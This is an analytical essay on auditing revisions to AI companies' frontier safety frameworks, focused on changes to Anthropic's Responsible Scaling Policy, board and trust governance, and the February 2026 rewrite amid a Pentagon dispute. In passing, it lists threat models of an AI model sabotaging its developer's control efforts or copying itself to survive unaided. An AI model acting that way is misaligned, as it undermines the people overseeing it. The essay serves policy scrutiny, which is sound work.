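# How outsiders can audit changes to frontier AI safety frameworks

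## What frontier safety frameworks are and how they come to be revised

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and managing catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models, such as a model helping terrorists make a biological weapon or sabotaging its developer's attempts to control it. AI companies began publishing frameworks in 2023 and have revised them often since. Some revisions add duties, while others are weakenings, which allow something the earlier text ruled out or drop something it required. A weakening may be a sensible correction that the company had long planned or a concession to rivals, investors or governments, and outsiders can rarely tell which from the new text alone. To find out, they need to know what frameworks contain, why they change and who has the authority to change them.

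### The parts of a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the frameworks start from threat models, plausible routes from an AI system to a catastrophe. The three most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself, which could speed up every other danger. For each threat, the company usually sets a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Some safeguards protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and others limit what users can get the model to do.

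The basic unit of a framework is an if-then commitment. For example, under the May 2025 framework of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, then Anthropic had to have a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) in place before general release. These included filters on the model's inputs and outputs, controls on who could use the model without the filters, rewards for outsiders who found ways round them, and security for the model's weights. The rule rested on a general promise at the start of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptably low.

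Even a rule this short requires judgement about how much help is "significant", which tests would reveal it, and whether the filters are good enough. Under the current version of Anthropic's framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, usually make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may do next.

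Frameworks differ in what they contain. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. OpenAI sets two thresholds. It does not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at "Critical" it requires safeguards even while the model is still in development. Only three of the nine elements that METR looked for appeared in every framework: safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability, and a provision for updating the policy, which meant that every company had said from the start that its promises might change.

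### Origins and versions

METR introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September of that year. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish frameworks of their own. Four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, though Anthropic still describes the RSP as voluntary and uses separate documents to address statutory duties that go beyond it.

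Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of the versions of its safety framework, with a dated note on each. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, METR's comparison gives the versions in force in December 2025.

| Company and framework | Version | Date | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First framework |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | New thresholds; less prescriptive tests and safeguards |
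| | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two |
| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer kinds of insider |
| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Full rewrite; company plans separated from advice to the industry |
| | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified |
| | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust gains powers over external review |
| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons revised |
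| | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; fewer staff see full risk reports |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2 | In force December 2025 | Covers biological and chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement risks |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0 | In force December 2025 | Covers misuse, AI research and misalignment |

Version 3.4 appears to be the latest RSP as of early December 2026, but Anthropic plans more changes. A company roadmap of 19 October promised a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also described voluntary steps, which the company hopes "to formalize over time", towards the legislation he wants. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that one of these steps,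 having outside evaluators work inside the company, has already begun. Such commitments can matter as much as the framework, but the RSP's rules on amendment do not cover them until Anthropic writes them into the RSP.

### Why companies expect to revise

Anthropic calls the RSP a "living document". When it announced the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings from more than two years of use. The company's changelog, a dated list of changes between versions, supports this in some detail, and three kinds of difficulty recur in it.

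Frameworks are sometimes revised because a threshold proves ambiguous. Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and redefined it in February 2026 in terms of AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. These differ because doubling the input to research need not double the resulting progress. In April Anthropic settled on the first meaning. Its example supposes that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective, so that effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, so effective scale grows by a factor of about 9 × 9 = 81.

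By July, discussion had exposed another gap. It was unclear whether progress that was steady or even slowing, but far faster than it would have been without AI tools, would cross the threshold. Anthropic decided that it would not, because the AI-driven gains might simply keep offsetting a slowdown from other causes. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The decision matters because a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and a heavily redacted risk report on such a model must go to an external reviewer. Anthropic presents the July change as a statement of what the threshold was for. Anyone who had read the earlier wording the other way would see it as a weakening, and both descriptions can be fair.

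Tests also go out of date. The first RSP relied on evaluations specified in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is still well short of a threshold. It explained that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The same revision removed some numerical rules, including a requirement to test with a sixfold margin between current models and the danger point. Anthropic said evaluation science was not yet advanced enough to predict the size of such a margin confidently.

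Companies also revise their frameworks when their view of the threats changes. The first RSP treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic later concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not warrant them, and turned the trigger into a checkpoint that prompts further testing. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders; until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft by one of a few employees. Anthropic based its far larger rewrite of February 2026, which remains in dispute, on the argument that if a careful company paused alone, the least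 careful ones might set the pace of development.

### The author of the promise can rewrite it

Most of these reasons are legitimate, and a framework that nobody could amend would soon be a bad one. But they all come from the company that benefits when a rule is relaxed. Anthropic's first revision shows how hard it can be to tell legitimate reasons from self-interested ones.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and disclosed four shortfalls. It responded to three of them by changing the policy's text. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended, and the new text extended the interval to six months. It had replaced the specified autonomy tests without amending the policy, which on one reading required an amendment, and the new wording resolved that ambiguity. Its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the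 sixfold margin, and the new text replaced the margin with informal estimates. The fourth shortfall was that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and Anthropic began to track those gaps.

Anthropic's account is plausible. Three days is a trivial delay, a longer interval leaves time for better tests, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses voluntarily and judged that they posed minimal risk. But a company that found the rules inconvenient could have made the same amendments and given the same explanation. Nothing in the published record of that revision rules this out, so readers' conclusions will depend largely on how much they already trusted Anthropic.

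The company says it will try not to lower the public goals for safety work in its separate Frontier Safety Roadmap simply because it has failed to reach them. It plainly recognizes the temptation to do so, but the RSP's clause on changes to the policy itself contains no such commitment.

### Who approves a change

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board of directors approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in the changelog. The officer also decides how to interpret the existing policy, so the same person may rule on an ambiguity and then propose the wording that removes it.

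The RSP provides for consulting the trust on changes to the policy but gives it no veto over them. The trust has more power over some decisions made under the policy. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report behind the decision, so the trust can block the decision. However, the RSP doesn't let the trust veto a change to this approval requirement.

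The trust's main power is over Anthropic's board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns, and it created the trust to help keep that balance. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, describes the trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that carries no economic rights but generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. If the trustees objected to a weakening of the safety framework, they could in principle replace the directors who had voted for it.

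As of October 2026, the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. One seat had been empty since August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

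How much the trust could do against a determined management is less clear. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong written shortly before the share sale, reports that the trust chose four of the seven directors but that one of its seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, with the chief executive able to break a tie. Under that arrangement, the chief executive, who proposes changes to the RSP, could also have decided a split vote on them.

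The sale took place on 19 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026). Anthropic had stated in the prospectus that, once the sale took place, a company owned by the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. After a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

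The agreement that governs the trust was not public when loops wrote, so outsiders had to guess how shareholders might dissolve it. The RSP also does not require Anthropic to publish the trustees' advice on a proposed change. Outsiders can learn from the clause that the trust must be consulted, but they cannot tell whether the trustees supported or opposed a particular revision.

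## Preplanned revision and capitulation: definitions and what counts as evidence

Outsiders who ask whether the trustees backed a revision usually also want to know whether the company would have made the change anyway. When a revision weakens the framework, its defenders tend to say the company had planned it for a long time, and its critics tend to say the company gave in. Some changes fit both descriptions, and others fit neither.

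### Two definitions

A preplanned revision is a change whose content the company had settled before the pressure in question arose. A capitulation is a change the company would not have made, or would have made in a different form or at a different time, without outside pressure. Outside pressure means demands and incentives from rivals, investors, customers or governments. It does not include new evidence about how dangerous a model is, even when it comes from outside the company.

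Showing that a change was preplanned requires getting the dates right. Showing that it was a capitulation is harder, because it requires establishing what the company would have done without pressure. American courts call this but-for causation. The law firm Kutak Rock (2020) told its clients that in *Comcast*, a race discrimination case, the Supreme Court read the statute as requiring courts to consider what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white, and thought this fit the ordinary rule for proving causation. Some American discrimination law uses a looser test, under which a bad motive counts even if other motives also played a part. That test would suit safety frameworks badly, because competition affects almost everything an AI company does, so almost every revision would count as a capitulation.

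But-for tests have a known weakness when there is more than one sufficient cause. Suppose an investor and a minister separately demand that a company weaken its framework in the same way, and either demand would have been enough. The company would have made the change without the investor's demand or without the minister's, so neither demand passes the test by itself. The definition of capitulation avoids this problem by applying the test to all outside pressure together.

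Some changes are neither preplanned revisions nor capitulations. Suppose a company's rival releases a powerful model in February. In March the company's engineers discover that a test in its framework gives mostly false alarms, and in April the company drops the test. Before February it had no plan to drop the test, but it would have done so whatever the rival did. The change may well be a good one.

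Other changes are both preplanned revisions and capitulations. Suppose investors have complained for years about a company's promise to delay risky releases. In January the company gives in to them and writes a new text without the promise. In November a minister threatens to cancel a contract unless the company drops the promise, and in December the company publishes the January text. The revision was planned before the minister's threat, but the company would never have written it without the investors' pressure, so it is also a capitulation to them. Anyone who calls a change preplanned therefore has to say which pressure the plan came before.

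Real cases may be just as hard to classify. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had been pushing for the change since February 2025. He gives design flaws in the earlier policy as the main reason, and says the unfavourable political climate was "pretty old news" by the time of the rewrite. But a revision that owes much to a long-standing condition can also have a long paper trail.

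### Content, date and announcement

Pressure sometimes affects only one part of a revision. Suppose a company settles a new text in May and plans to publish it in October. In June a government threatens to stop buying from the company, which publishes the same text the next day. The company had planned the content but not the June date, and because it would not have made the change in June without the threat, the revision as a whole counts as a capitulation. Calling it only preplanned or only a capitulation would mislead people. The date matters because, if the company had a model ready in July that the old text would have held back, publishing four months early meant the old rule never applied to that model.

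Pressure that affects only how a company announces a change does not make the change preplanned or a capitulation, since the text and the date stay as they would have been. The announcement can still mislead outsiders. A company whose government dislikes safety rules might present an old plan as a concession to please officials, while a company worried about its reputation might present a concession as an old plan. Even honest insiders may disagree about why a change happened. Karnofsky says people at Anthropic give different accounts of what changed because they understood the original policy's goals differently, and he thinks his own account and the leadership's are both honest.

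Narrower claims are therefore better, such as that the company had settled the content before the threat, or that it would have published in the same month without the threat. These claims also need different evidence. An early draft is evidence about the content, but evidence about the date would have to be something like a publication schedule from before the threat. Drafts of the public statement might show whether someone changed the explanation late.

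### The argument for audit trails

An audit trail is a set of dated records that lets someone reconstruct how a decision was made. For a safety framework, the useful ones are deliberation records: drafts, memos, minutes and votes, each marked with the date it was made.

1. Outsiders cannot observe motives.
2. Pressure cannot shape a record that someone made before the pressure began.
3. If the final text matches the record, the pressure did not shape the content.

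An outsider who has a matching record from before the pressure could therefore rule out the pressure as the source of the content, without knowing what anyone was thinking.

Outsiders mostly cannot determine the motives behind a revision. Insiders sometimes explain themselves at length, as Karnofsky has, but outsiders have nothing to check those explanations against. There may also be no single motive, since directors can approve the same text for different reasons. If anything, this strengthens the case for using dated drafts as evidence, because they are informative even when the question of motive has no clear answer.

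The premise about timing holds for pressure that nobody foresaw, but it can fail when a company expects the pressure, as companies often do. Suppose a company plans to sell shares in the spring and expects investors to dislike its promise to pause development if risks grow too high. It drops the promise the previous autumn, before any investor objects. Every record of the decision predates the pressure, but the company wouldn't have written any of them if it hadn't expected that pressure.

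Revising a rule early is not a sign of bad faith either. Some readers asked why Anthropic had not waited until the last moment, in case its more ambitious safeguards worked out. Karnofsky replied that the old policy was distorting the company's work every day, and that a last-moment change might signal a race to the bottom far more strongly than a principled revision would. If he is right, responsible companies will tend to revise a rule before it starts to constrain them, so their drafts will predate the pressure whether or not they had that pressure in mind.

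Securities law has faced a similar difficulty. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, gave company insiders a defence against charges of insider trading if they traded under a written plan adopted before they were aware of the inside information. The SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) explains that the defence was for people who could show that the information had played no part in their decision. The defence depends on when the insider learned the news, which may be long before the public did. The equivalent for a framework would be to compare the date of the draft with the date when the company first expected the pressure. That comparison is the right one but hard to make, because most of the evidence about what a company expected is also inside the company.

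The premise about matching texts seems to me the weakest of the three, if only because companies write more drafts than they use.

Suppose a policy team writes five drafts in January, ranging from stricter than the current framework to much laxer, and the chief executive rejects the laxest. In June a large customer threatens to leave, so the company adopts the laxest draft and shows outsiders only that one. The final text matches a genuine January draft word for word, but the company adopted that draft because of the customer's threat.

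A record that shows a decision is therefore much stronger evidence than one that shows an option. The Supreme Court's *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001) is helpful here, though it is easy to read too much into it. A school district transferred an employee a month after receiving the complaint in the employee's lawsuit, but it had already been contemplating the transfer when it learned of the suit. KMM's *Supreme Court Decision Provides More Support for Summary Judgment in Title VII Cases* quotes the Court as saying that going ahead with something "previously contemplated, though not yet definitively determined" was no evidence of causation.

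The court reasoned that suspicious timing proves little when the employer was already considering the step. That does not mean the transfer would certainly have gone ahead without the lawsuit. Both sides in that case also agreed that the employer had considered the transfer earlier, whereas with a framework, whether the company had considered the change earlier is often disputed. An early draft that a company had only considered weakens an accusation based on timing, but it does not make the revision preplanned, because the company had not yet decided anything.

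Insider trading also offers some evidence of how people behave when an early document can protect them. Several academic studies found that insiders who traded under written plans consistently did better than insiders who traded without them, which would be surprising if the plans kept inside information out of their trading decisions. According to the SEC, some insiders adopted several overlapping plans and then cancelled selected trades once they had inside information, so they could choose late which trades to keep. Others began trading shortly after adopting a plan, sometimes on the same day. David Larcker and colleagues examined sales between January 2016 and May 2020 and found that trades within 30 days of a plan's adoption were about 50% larger than trades six or more months after it.

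In 2022 the SEC kept the defence for preplanned trades but tightened it. It added a cooling-off period between adopting a plan and trading, and required directors and officers to certify that they were adopting the plan in good faith. It also restricted overlapping plans and limited insiders to one single-trade plan in any twelve months. So a pre-dated document can still be useful after people have learned to abuse it, provided that someone limits how many a person can hold in reserve.

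Draft frameworks are in some ways weaker evidence than trading plans. A trading plan normally runs unless the insider cancels it, while a draft has no effect until the company adopts it. Researchers could also detect abuse of trading plans by measuring the profits, but nobody has a comparable measure of what a company gains from a convenient revision.

### How far a matching draft should move an outsider

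Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a rough idea of what such a draft is worth. Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that a revision was preplanned. If it was, the chance that a matching early draft exists is 0.9, allowing for companies that settle things in conversation or lose their files. If it was not, the chance is 0.3, because policy staff try out many ideas and one of them will sometimes resemble the final text. Suppose also that the company releases a matching draft whenever it has one. After the release, the probability that the revision was preplanned is

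(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 75%.

Out of 200 such revisions, 100 are preplanned, and 90 of those come with a matching draft. Of the other 100, 30 also come with one. An outsider who sees a matching draft is therefore looking at one of 120 revisions, 90 of which are preplanned.

Now suppose the company keeps many rival drafts and releases only the one that matches. The chance of finding a match when the revision was not preplanned rises from 0.3 to, say, 0.7. The probability that the revision was preplanned is then 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.35), or about 56%, hardly better than the even odds the outsider started with. This takes only a few drafts. If each draft independently has a 0.3 chance of matching, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, with three drafts and about 0.76 with four. The number of drafts therefore matters to an outsider almost as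 much as whether one of them matches.

The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. With a single draft, someone who began at 20% would move to about 43%, and someone who began at 80% would move to about 92%. They would still disagree about whether the revision was probably preplanned.

If a company would have released any matching draft it had, its failure to release one lowers the probability that the revision was preplanned from 50% to 12.5%. But companies also keep drafts private for reasons such as legal advice or trade secrets. If they release matching drafts only half the time, whether or not the revision was preplanned, the probability falls only to about 39%. The absence of a draft is therefore stronger evidence when the company has promised in advance to release its records.

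These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The remaining 25% in the first calculation includes unplanned changes that followed new evidence, so it is not the probability of capitulation. The 75% includes some revisions whose content was preplanned but whose date was not, and some that responded to an older pressure than the one under discussion.

### Whether the origin of a change matters

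If Karnofsky is right, much of this section is irrelevant. He wishes people would judge a revision on its merits, without a strong presumption that change in itself is either bad or fine. He thinks good policies should be hard to change for bad reasons, but that this doesn't justify making every policy hard to change.

The objection is strong, because the origin of a change is a poor guide to whether the change is good. If a government bullied a company into dropping a useless test, the revision would be a capitulation, but an outsider who cared only about reducing risk would want to keep it. The same outsider would want to reverse a revision that dropped a vital test, even if the company had spent two years preplanning it.

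Karnofsky also argues that the presumption itself does harm. AI changes quickly, and a company that has committed to the wrong safeguard will assign its best safety staff to it instead of to something more useful. People who think a requirement is unreasonable will try to satisfy only its letter. Rigid rules can even distort risk assessments. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had crossed certain thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow down unilaterally, which Karnofsky thought would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of those thresholds, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

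If companies learn that they can never relax a commitment without disgrace, they will make fewer and weaker ones. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had known how people would treat later changes. He never thought the policy's benefits depended on ironclad promises. A public goal can drive work inside a company because missing it would be embarrassing. He credits the RSP with getting many separate teams to cooperate on making Claude harder to trick into helping with weapons.

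Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts much of this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he says it was better for Anthropic to admit that it would not keep its earlier promises than to break them quietly later, but he objects that people had relied on them. On his view, a company can be right to withdraw a promise and still owe something for having made it, and apologizing for a bad promise does not undo the harm to those who believed it. Other people's anger also helped enforce the promise, so citing that anger as a reason to make fewer commitments, as he thinks Karnofsky does, amounts to complaining that the enforcement worked.

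Accounts differ on how much people relied on the promises. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. One employee, Evan Hubinger, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear, and later explained that he was describing the text, not promising that it would never change. Another, Drake Thomas, conceded that in 2023 and 2024 the company and its staff had made the commitments look more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that the RSP had played some part in recruitment. A commenter on Karnofsky's post said that people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen few specifics about who promised what or who acted on it.

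That request is fair, but the public evidence only partly meets it. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early post by someone who was helping to develop the idea, supports policies like Anthropic's partly because they make a pause more likely if safeguards fall behind. This shows that at least one informed supporter expected the promise to have some effect, but not that anyone took a job or gave up another plan because of it.

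Anthropic had also always reserved the right to amend the policy, which makes it harder to argue that anyone could reasonably have relied on it to last forever. Habryka replies with an analogy in which a website assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages. A week later, the website amends the policy, as the policy allows, and shares them. The user would reasonably feel deceived. Even when a promise can be amended, people can presumably expect the company not to drop it lightly, and to warn those who depend on it when it begins to have doubts.

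Under the reliance argument, an early draft can count against a company as well as for it. Suppose a company decides in January to drop a promise, drafts the change that month and publishes it in December. The draft is good evidence that a threat in November did not shape the content, but it is equally good evidence that the company let people rely for eleven months on a promise it meant to withdraw. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, pressed Anthropic on when it had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment, and whether it had told its staff. Thomas replied that there had been no single moment of decision. Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the rewrite only "very recently", although staff had seen similar drafts for at least three months. A company that says it decided late is less open to blame for keeping quiet, but it has a weaker claim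 to have planned the change before any recent pressure.

A more practical difficulty with Karnofsky's proposal is that outsiders often cannot judge the merits, and sometimes the company cannot either. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the risk from weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If people with full access to the models cannot determine how large a risk is, readers of a changelog are unlikely to know whether a safeguard against it is justified.

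Careful outsiders can make some progress. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, judge the rewrite on its merits, much as Karnofsky would wish. Their first reaction was rather negative, but it became more positive as they studied the details, partly because the new policy promised more transparency. But they also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They conclude that whether the change does good on balance depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

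That conclusion makes the origin of the change relevant again. How a company will carry out a flexible policy depends heavily on what it does when the policy becomes burdensome, and its past behaviour under pressure is some of the best evidence about that. An outsider can use this evidence without presuming that change is bad. Karnofsky himself wants revisions to face some friction and significant scrutiny, so the disagreement is partly about how much a company should have to explain. It may have to explain very little about a change such as testing models every six months instead of every three, because anyone can weigh the case for it. But when a company relaxes a threshold because of test results it will not publish, outsiders may have to rely mostly on the history of the decision.

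## Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 as a test case

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a good test case for these distinctions because three pressures might explain it, and there is some evidence on each. On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published version 3.0, the US defence secretary threatened to punish the company unless it loosened other safety rules. Anthropic's rivals were continuing to develop AI without equivalent promises. Anthropic's own models were also approaching capability thresholds that might have obliged it to stop training.

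### The old and new rules on pausing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) details the old promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and version 2.2 did not change those details. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not implement them immediately, the company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those measures were inadequate, it had to replace the model with a weaker one or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause training on any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

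That pause rule named only the ASL-3 security standard, which Anthropic had put in place by May 2025. In 2026, only the general promise combined with two higher thresholds might still have stopped the company. One threshold covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and the other covered models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic expected both to require ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop state hackers from stealing the weights, but it had never fully defined that standard.

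The old policy also had an exception for unsafe rivals. If another company passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, a description that leaves out this exception.

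Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) turned the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following them alone. The policy kept a duty to delay in two situations, both of which depend on what competitors are doing.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | No training or deployment without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Company plans, plus recommendations to the industry that Anthropic may not follow alone |
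| Duty to pause or delay | Applies whenever the required security is missing | Applies if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all close competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic does less |
| Models already in use | Anthropic must withdraw a model if nothing else reduces the risk enough | No equivalent duty |
| Unsafe rivals | Anthropic may lower its requirements after admitting the danger | Anthropic may proceed, but must explain its reasoning in a published report |

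Versions 2.2 and 3.0 differ most in what happens when Anthropic is unsure. Suppose it has a dangerous model with weak security and cannot tell whether its nearest rival is a month or a year behind. Version 2.2 required it to pause unless it could show that the exception applied. Version 3.0 allows it to go ahead unless it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its competitors are safe. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, so in many cases it will probably be allowed to go ahead by default.

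The rewrite weakened the framework by any reasonable reading, but it also added duties. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones it uses for large-scale autonomous research. In it, Anthropic must disclose when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. If the public version of a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information, an external reviewer must see a nearly complete copy and publish a commentary.

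Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. He concludes that the new policy contains no hard commitments. This conclusion is fair for the safeguards but too strong for the reporting requirements, since anyone can see whether a Risk Report is late.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but refused to allow two uses of its models, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human involvement. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols* cites a Semafor report that the Pentagon asked in December 2025 whether it could use a model to shoot down incoming missiles autonomously. Anthropic reportedly told officials to check with it first, though it was willing to make an exception for missile defence.

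Scientific American dates the real escalation to 3 January 2026, when American special forces raided Venezuela and captured Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that the forces had used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with the defence contractor Palantir. The Pentagon then signalled that it might label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which could force other defence contractors to remove Claude from sensitive work.

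On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until that Friday to let the military use its technology as it saw fit. If Anthropic refused, it would lose the contract and face the supply-chain label, according to Duffy and Eadicicco's CNN report, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*. Hegseth also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to cooperate. One passage in the CNN report puts the ultimatum a day before the new policy, but another dates both to 24 February, as does Gizmodo.

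Anthropic held to its two limits, and the Pentagon carried out its threat to designate the company. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and legal analysts at Lawfare thought the designation was a questionable use of a power meant for foreign adversaries. No other AI company, including Chinese ones, had faced an equivalent sanction.

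The dates of the dispute and the rewrite overlap. The 19 February date comes from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of the company's former goals, and the hour of TIME's story comes from Issuepedia's wiki record of it, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

| Date | Pentagon dispute | Rewrite of the RSP |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | Holden Karnofsky begins pushing for the change, by his own account |
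| Late November 2025 or earlier | | Staff see similar drafts, according to Mowshowitz |
| December 2025 | Pentagon asks about missile defence | |
| 3 January 2026 | Raid on Venezuela | |
| 10 February | | Anthropic reports difficulty ruling out a threshold |
| 19 February | | Anthropic sets a Roadmap goal |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Amodei and issues the ultimatum | TIME reports the rewrite at 3 pm Eastern; version 3.0 takes effect |
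| 27 February | Deadline | |
| Afterwards | Anthropic refuses; designation and lawsuit | |

### Who produced the evidence

Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from Anthropic or its staff, and most of it appeared on the day of the change or later.

| Evidence | Who produced it | Public before the change? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pentagon** | | | |
| Denial of any link | Anthropic, to the Wall Street Journal | No | No |
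| Push for the change since February 2025 | Karnofsky, who led the drafting | No | Only by asking colleagues |
| Roadmap goal dated 19 February | Anthropic | No | Not the date, though staff might confirm it |
| Early sight of a draft | METR, which reviewed it | No | Yes, if METR gives the date |
| First Risk Report | Anthropic | No | The length, but not when work began |
| Refusal and designation | Anthropic and the Pentagon | No, both came later | Yes |
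| **Competition** | | | |
| Argument about collective action | Anthropic, in version 3.0 | No | The words, but not the motive |
| Remarks to TIME | Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer | No | The words, but not the motive |
| Exception for unsafe rivals | Anthropic, in version 2.1 | Yes | Yes |
| **Approaching thresholds** | | | |
| Notice of 10 February | Anthropic | Yes | The wording, but not the judgement behind it |
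| Pressure on risk assessments | Karnofsky | No | No |

The two items that were public beforehand relate to competition and thresholds. Outsiders have only later statements about the Pentagon and what they can infer from the work and the events.

### Did the Pentagon cause the change?

Some journalists thought the timing was enough to link the rewrite to the Hegseth standoff. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* observes that the company chose the day the Hegseth news broke to drop its central promise. Gizmodo was more careful, allowing that Anthropic may always have meant to loosen its rules that week, but it still found the change hard to separate from the standoff.

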